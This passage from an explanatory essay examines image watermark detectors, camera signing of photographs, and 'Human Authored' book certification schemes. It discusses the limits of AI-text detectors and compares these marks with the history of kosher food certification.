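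There is good reason to restrict detectors, because someone with unlimited access can alter a marked picture a little at a time, testing each version until the detector no longer finds the watermark. The same method could help a forger add a false watermark to a real photograph. Young and colleagues therefore advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or different keys, before opening a detector to the public. However, California's AI Transparency Act requires AI providers to give the public a tool that detects their content.

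A compromise would be to license detectors to several outside bodies, such as news agencies and universities, so that they could repeat a disputed test without the detector being open to everyone. Young and colleagues describe a watermark of this kind, which only selected parties can detect. Two laboratories with their own copies of the detector could at least have established whether the White House picture contained a watermark.

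### Pictures without a signature

Most photographers still don't have a camera that can sign photos. Leica builds signing into several models, and Canon launched a system for news organisations in May 2026. Fujifilm and Panasonic support the standard but have not released anything that uses it. On 2 December Sony opened its signing service, previously limited to news organisations, to individuals who own one of ten models.

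Sony's signing licence costs $24.99 a year before tax. A free plan adds one verification credit a month, and 30 credits a month cost another $7.99 monthly, for a total of about $121 a year. That is little compared with the price of the cameras, and a working professional may hardly notice it, but a student who films a police beating with an old phone will not have bought a licence beforehand.

California will require manufacturers to let users add origin data on cameras and other recording devices produced for sale there from 2028. This should widen access over time, but it does nothing for devices that people already own. Young and colleagues worry that the law's wording could lead platforms to display insecure data that anyone can edit, which would increase false assurance even as wider access reduced exclusion.

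The human rights group WITNESS, which supports people who film abuses, warned in 2025 of a coming "digital divide" between content with provenance and content without it. Young and colleagues cite that warning in discussing people who record atrocities without access to signing tools. They expect readers to grow more sceptical of unsigned pictures as signed ones become common. The NSA guidance makes the same prediction but says a missing record should not automatically lower trust, because people may leave one out for privacy or lack the technology. The padlock study gives some idea of how strong this scepticism could be, at least among people who learn to look for the mark.

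The signature itself can endanger some witnesses. If a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, anyone who obtains two of the pictures can tell that they came from one camera. A protester who posts one picture under their own name and another anonymously could therefore be identified, even if neither record contains a name. The location and time in a record could also identify them.

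Unsigned material becomes more suspicious as more people sign, even when signing is optional. Someone who leaves material unsigned to stay safe looks the same as someone hiding a forgery. The C2PA replies that the system is voluntary, and its specification describes adoption as opt-in. Creators can also decide how much information to include, and the coalition has said that it does not intend a two-tier system of signed and unsigned material.

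Technical protection would help more than a right to opt out. Microsoft has described methods that let software confirm a picture's authenticity while protecting the signer's identity. They range from pseudonyms to stronger forms of anonymity, and the company has released an open-source prototype of the most private ones. But the harder it is to link pictures to a camera, the harder it may be to find and exclude a camera that signs fakes.

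Witnesses may also be offline. Signing on a company's servers is the most secure method, but it doesn't work during an internet shutdown, and in some places contacting the server could itself be risky. Young and colleagues therefore want secure signing inside the device to become widely available, including where connections are poor.

Until then, what checking tools display for an unsigned picture matters a good deal. The review suggests that, once records are common, tools could display a message that the picture's origin cannot be established. That wording is more accurate than a warning, and it allows for other evidence, such as a second recording of the same event from another angle.

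## Marks for human-made work, compared with kosher supervision

A camera can sign a picture when it takes it, but no device records who chose the words of a novel as it is written. Writers and artists who want to show that they work without AI have turned to simpler marks. By March 2026 BBC News had found at least eight schemes, with wording such as "No AI Was Used" and "Proudly Human", according to PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026). Some companies write their own labels. Faber and Faber stamps some of its books "Human Written", and the 2024 film *Heretic* carried a notice that its makers had used no generative AI.

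Like a mark for human-made work, kosher supervision covers a process the buyer can't see. Agencies certify that food meets Jewish dietary law. This system was notorious for fraud in the United States before it became widely trusted, so its history may suggest what a human-made mark would need to be reliable.

### What the marks require

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its "Human Authored" mark for members in January 2025 and opened it in March 2026 to anyone who publishes a book in the United States. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Publishers Weekly (2026). To qualify, a book's text must have been written by one or more people, apart from a trivial amount such as spell-check corrections. Each author signs a licence promising this, and each book gets a number that readers can look up in a public database.

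If an author breaks the promise, the Guild can sue for breach of contract and trademark infringement, and the false claim may also be consumer fraud, according to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* notes that the licence also lets the Guild make the author tell distributors and customers that the book did not qualify.

Britain's Society of Authors launched its own version of Human Authored at the London Book Fair in March 2026. Its members sign a similar declaration, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. Dillon's *Human Authored* (2026) reports that after almost six months, more than 1,400 authors had joined and registered over 2,000 books. The Writers' Union of Canada followed in November, opening its scheme to its almost 3,000 members, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026).

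Books By People, a British company, certifies what it calls "Organic Literature" and charges publishers instead of authors. It asks for more evidence than the writers' organisations do, including an account of how the author created the book and the history of the manuscript. Verify My Writing asks for no promise and instead runs the text through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote.

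| Scheme | Fee | Evidence | AI text or help it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Authored (US) | Free for members, $10 a title for others | Signed licence and proof of identity | A trifling amount of text |
| Human Authored (UK) | Free for members | Signed declaration | Spelling, grammar, brainstorming, research |
| Books By People | Depends on the publisher's turnover and number of titles | Account of the writing, manuscript history, text analysis | Spelling and formatting |
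| Verify My Writing | Up to $90 for a scan, $10 for certificates | The text itself | Whatever still leaves a score of 95 out of 100 |
| The Authenticity Initiative | $50 a year | Pledge, plus a look at the author's online presence | No AI-generated content |
| Not By AI | Free and paid versions | Pledge from free users | Up to a tenth of a website's content |

Writer Beware is the source for the fees charged by Verify My Writing and The Authenticity Initiative, and Hackaday is the source for Not By AI's rule. The Authenticity Initiative says it will remove from its list any author who knowingly used AI, and permanently ban that pen name. This penalty is mild because an author can easily choose another pen name.

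### Where "human-made" stops

A novelist might ask a chatbot for a plot and a cast of characters, then write every sentence alone. This novel would fail the Books By People definition quoted in Rare Book Monthly, which requires structure, voice and character development to originate with the author. Whether it qualifies for the Guild's mark is less clear. The Guild's definition covers only the text, which a person wrote, but its FAQ allows outlining with AI only "at a very high level" and says that using AI to develop characters and plot goes against the spirit of the mark. An author who read only the definition could sign the licence in good faith.

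Other definitions are looser. Authortegrity, a service that opened in 2024 and was on hold by January 2026, counted a book as human-authored if a person had originally created or written at least half of it. According to Website Planet, Not By AI lets users translate their work with AI, so a machine might have produced every word on a page with its badge, although a person wrote the original. The Guild requires a separate certificate for a translation.

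New marks for human-made work keep appearing. In February 2026 the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/009* listed an application for "Guaranteed Human", covering books, broadcasting and music publishing. Amna Khan, a consumer expert at Manchester Metropolitan University, told the BBC that competing definitions were confusing people and that a universal one was essential. American organic food had the same problem until the federal government adopted a single set of rules, but no government has defined "human-made" for books.

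A single definition might still be hard to apply. Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher, told the BBC that AI is now part of so many tools that it is difficult to establish what "AI-free" means. She would prefer a graded system to a yes-or-no label. Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use.

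Authors may not know whether their own book qualifies for a human-made mark. In 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American release of Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* and stopped selling it in Britain, after allegations that AI had written it. Ballard denied using AI but told the New York Times that someone hired to edit the book had used it, according to the Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*. The book had no human-made mark, but if Ballard's account is right, an author in her position could have signed the Guild's promise honestly and still been wrong.

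### Why certifiers don't test the book

The Authors Guild says it knows of no truly reliable way to test whether a text contains AI-generated material. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, it tried five detectors on ten of its own articles. All ten were published by 2022, before generative AI was widely available, so a perfect detector would have found no AI text in them.

| Detector | Share of each article flagged as AI-written |
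|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 0–1% |
| Grammarly | 0–9% |
| ZeroGPT | 5–76% |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71–100% |

ZeroGPT flagged two-thirds of an obituary of the novelist Joan Didion. The two best detectors did very well, but ten articles are too few to show how often they wrongly flag human writing. A detector that wrongly flagged one human article in ten would clear all ten about 35 per cent of the time. The test also included no AI-written text, so a program that always returned zero would have received the top score.

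Small error rates matter when a certifier has to judge every book. The American and British schemes had certified at least 7,000 titles by September 2026. If all 7,000 were human-written, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human-written books would produce 70 false accusations. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used a version of Pangram on almost half a million webpages. That use is safer because researchers can correct an overall estimate for a known error rate, but a certifier cannot correct a judgement about a single book that way.

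Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text could check only part of what some marks certify. It might establish that a person chose the words of a crime novel, but it couldn't determine from those words whether a person or a chatbot thought of the murderer's motive.

Readers noticed that the AI detector Pangram rated one of the five winning stories in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize as 100 per cent AI-generated. The prize's organisers and *Granta*, which published the story, stood by it and said that detectors are imperfect. The dispute is hard to settle because the score is not proof, though it is evidence, and the author has no simple way to prove that a person wrote the story.

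### What a signed promise keeps out

The Guild's precautions target people who flood online shops with AI-generated books. An author may certify only ten titles a year without special permission, and non-members must show identity documents to an outside company. Someone who produces 500 books a year would need dozens of real people to sign for them. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, told Publishers Weekly that scammers tend not to put in much effort.

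These limits do much less to stop a person with one AI-written book. Publishing commentator Jane Friedman, a Guild member who also has a marketing partnership with it, worries more about established authors who are not entirely honest than about scammers. After a few conversations with small presses that use Pangram, Friedman guessed that between a quarter and half of current books, especially non-fiction, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. If that is right, their authors would be ordinary people with real names, most of whom could pass an identity check.

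Rasenberger replied that most authors are honest, and that few would risk a liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a mark they don't need. The Guild also argues that the mark is no more an honour system than any book contract, in which publishers rely on similar promises.

Contracts deter lying less when liars are rarely caught. If an author would owe $200,000 but has a one in 10,000 chance of having to pay it, the expected cost of lying is $20. The Guild has no reliable test, so it would usually need other evidence, such as a co-author's testimony or saved chatbot conversations. Rasenberger estimates that a lawsuit would cost the Guild at least six figures. Checking a non-member's identity leaves about $8 of the $10 fee, so the Guild would need fees from about 12,500 books, each by a different non-member, to pay for one $100,000 case. The Guild can also ask Amazon to remove a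 book, which costs less.

No certified book appears to have been publicly exposed as AI-written so far. This is only weak evidence that the promises are true, because few people are checking and their tools are poor. TRUSTe's seal also had few public scandals until Edelman counted the sites that carried it.

Writer Beware calls marks based on an honour system "deceptive by their very nature", because readers will assume that someone has checked the book. The criticism applies more to the word "certified" than to the author's promise. A line reading "the author states that no AI wrote this text" would be accurate and would still create legal liability. The Guild's logo has the words "Certifying Human Creativity in an AI World", which suggests that someone examined the book when no one did.

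The Guild may also find it awkward to investigate its own members. It offers them legal help when someone falsely accuses them of using AI, but the same accusation against a certified author should prompt it to investigate. Its incentives differ from TRUSTe's because it doesn't expect to make money from the mark. But it exists to defend writers, so it will be more inclined to believe them than to investigate.

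### Authors without a mark

An author quoted by Friedman asked whether a shopper who sees the mark on some books will assume the others were written by AI. At present that would be a serious mistake, because the few thousand marked titles are a tiny share of the books on sale, and even a strict reader has no reason to want a mark on a novel from 1995. The unravelling argument doesn't apply when so few honest authors have a mark.

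Some honest authors can't get a mark. The Guild sends authors of British books to the Society of Authors, whose scheme was still closed to non-members in September. A British novelist who was not a member and had not published in the United States could therefore use neither scheme. The society's scheme also accepts only books published since 2020 and does not yet cover illustrated works.

Under the Guild's rules, an anthology can use the mark only if all its contributors sign. If one of 20 writers doesn't want to send an identity document to a company abroad, the other 19 can't use the mark either. If none of them is a member, certifying the book costs $200 instead of $10.

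People suspect human-made work of being AI-generated even without marks, however. The photographer Robert Wilson told PetaPixel that sceptics online had dismissed a real photo shoot as AI-generated. People in experiments also mistake real news pictures for synthetic ones. The Authors Guild reports that some authors have changed their writing style so that it won't sound like AI. According to its *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026), publishers have already cancelled several books that supposedly contained AI text.

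A mark that rests on a promise does little to protect authors accused of lying about a book, because the accuser will also think they lied on the form. A mark based on drafts or other records would protect them better, because they could show the records to a publisher if accused.

### From kosher fraud to kosher agencies

Kosher law covers which animals people may eat, how a butcher must kill them, and which foods must stay apart. A factory can break the rules by using one wrong ingredient or running a forbidden product through the same pipes. A laboratory may detect pork in a sausage, but no test of beef shows that the butcher followed the rules for slaughter.

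Fraud and corruption plagued the American kosher meat trade from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s, according to the Cato Institute. In one case, investigators followed a truck to a factory and found an executive supervising the delivery of thirteen barrels of non-kosher brisket. By one account, the rabbis supervising the factory had been complicit for many years. According to The Jerusalem Post, a group of 13 kosher poultry distributors paid for the 1914 murder of Bernard Baff, a poultry retailer who had testified in a price-fixing case. New York City tried to police kosher fraud in the 1930s, but Jewish Review of Books' *Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System* says the problem was too big for government regulators.

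Private agencies did better. *Kosher* (2013), a history of the system by the law professor Timothy Lytton, credits them with uniform standards, rigorous training for inspectors, and internal checks against mistakes and misconduct. Over 300 certifiers now operate. Around the time the book was published, they covered more than 135,000 products from over 10,000 companies in the United States, according to the Cato Institute, and more products carried a kosher label than an organic one.

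Food companies pay these agencies, which also compete for clients. Food Safety News (2013) explains that this arrangement has led auditors elsewhere in the food industry to lower their standards to keep customers, but it presents kosher certification as an exception. Lytton attributes the difference partly to the buyers. Over 12 million Americans bought food because it was kosher, but only 8 per cent of them were religious Jews who bought nothing else, according to The Regulatory Review's *Could Kosher Certification Improve Food Safety and Nutritional Labeling?* (2013). The rest had reasons such as health, allergies or halal rules. The strict buyers, fewer than a million people, would abandon a mark they no longer trusted, which helped keep it reliable for everyone else.

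Agencies also depend on one another. A pickle maker buys vinegar and spices from other companies, which may each have a different certifier. The agency that certifies the pickles cannot inspect every supplier, so it accepts other agencies' approvals. If one agency carelessly approves a tank of vinegar, food in many factories can lose its kosher status, including food that carries a rival's mark. Agencies therefore have a reason to check one another's work, and an agency that exposes a lapse may also win new clients.

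When a scandal over vinegar hit the OK, one of the kosher certification agencies, other agencies suggested to its clients that they switch. The OK's head, Berel Levy, accused them of exploiting the scandal for profit. According to the Jewish Review of Books, the affair threatened confidence in kosher certification that had taken decades to build. Rivals therefore stood to gain clients from the OK's mistake, but also to lose from the damage to confidence in certification. If they had only stood to lose, they might have preferred to keep the mistake quiet.

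### How far to trust the kosher example

Lytton's account has the same weakness as the record of the human-made marks. Few public scandals may mean that lapses are rare, or that they are rarely discovered. Nobody seems to have counted mistakes in a random sample of certified kosher food, as Edelman did for websites. The change since the days of open racketeering is too large to dismiss, but we can't infer today's error rate from it.

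Historians also differ over what made the system work. *Who says It's Kosher?* attributes modern kosher regulation to rabbinical organisations, trademark law and factory management controls, which together handled the growing number of processed ingredients. On this view, a factory's records of what goes into each product and a trademark that an agency can defend in court matter more than competition between agencies.

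Critics of private certification say it is less open to public participation, less transparent and less accountable than government regulation. Lytton, in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, replies that kosher supervision and private fire-safety certification compare well with government regulation on all three points. That reply may apply only partly to books, because a strict kosher buyer can ask a rabbi which marks to trust, while readers have no similar adviser on marks for human-made work.

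### What human-made marks have and lack

Like kosher agencies, the Guild can use its trademark to take legal action against anyone who prints its logo without a licence, and its database makes unlicensed uses easy to spot. Authors who have a licence but don't deserve it are a harder problem.

Kosher agencies catch that kind of cheat by sending inspectors to the factory, but nobody can watch a novelist at home for three years. The closest substitute is the manuscript history that Books By People asks for. Most authors have drafts, notes and messages to an editor. A cheat would have to invent them, but AI can invent drafts too. The maker of WritersLogic, a program that records the writing process, commented under Friedman's article that people can easily fake revisions. An author can also get around a recording by reading AI text from one screen and typing it into another, which produces real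 keystrokes, just as pointing a camera at a screen produces a real photograph.

An editor who works with an author from outline to final draft may be the closest equivalent to a kosher inspector on site. Master Book Builders, a publishing services company, says it can verify manuscripts for its own label because it works with the author throughout, according to the Citizen Tribune's *Master Book Builders Introduces Its “Human Authored, Edited, and Designed” Label*. But the company is certifying books that it helped produce for paying clients. A kosher agency is also paid by the factory it inspects, but it does not help make the food.

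It is unclear whether enough readers care as much as strict kosher buyers do. Friedman found no studies showing that a human-made mark increases a book's market value, and said publishers didn't seem eager to certify. But one commenter under the article would refuse to read any book that a person hadn't written, and Friedman's copyeditor, an avid fiction reader, wanted a signal that meant more than "passed the captcha".

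The readers who put prizewinning stories through detectors are also vigilant, but their vigilance works less well than that of kosher buyers. A suspicious kosher buyer can alert an agency, which can inspect the factory's deliveries and find the wrong barrel, while a suspicious reader has only a percentage from a program. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), a Canadian writer who worked on the Writers' Union scheme complains of a "gotcha" trend in which people secretly run other writers' work through detectors and then denounce them. If keen readers can't confirm their suspicions, they may frighten honest authors as much as dishonest ones.

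Kosher agencies also have a reason to police one another, because a product certified by one agency can contain ingredients certified by another, such as the vinegar in a pickle. Human-made marks lack this mutual dependence, since a novel is not made from other certified novels. Books By People contrasts its method with "trust-based labels", but criticising a rival's method is easier than proving that a particular book should not have the rival's mark.

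The writers' organisations have one advantage here, because the American and British schemes are partners and share the Human Authored name. If a certified British novel turned out to be AI-written, American authors with the same words on their covers would suffer too, so each organisation has a reason to audit the other. The Society of Authors could ask for drafts and editors' letters for 100 books, a random 2 per cent of the 5,000 titles that the Guild had certified by March. The auditor would then not be the author's own union. An author could still fake the papers, but that would take more work than signing a false form.
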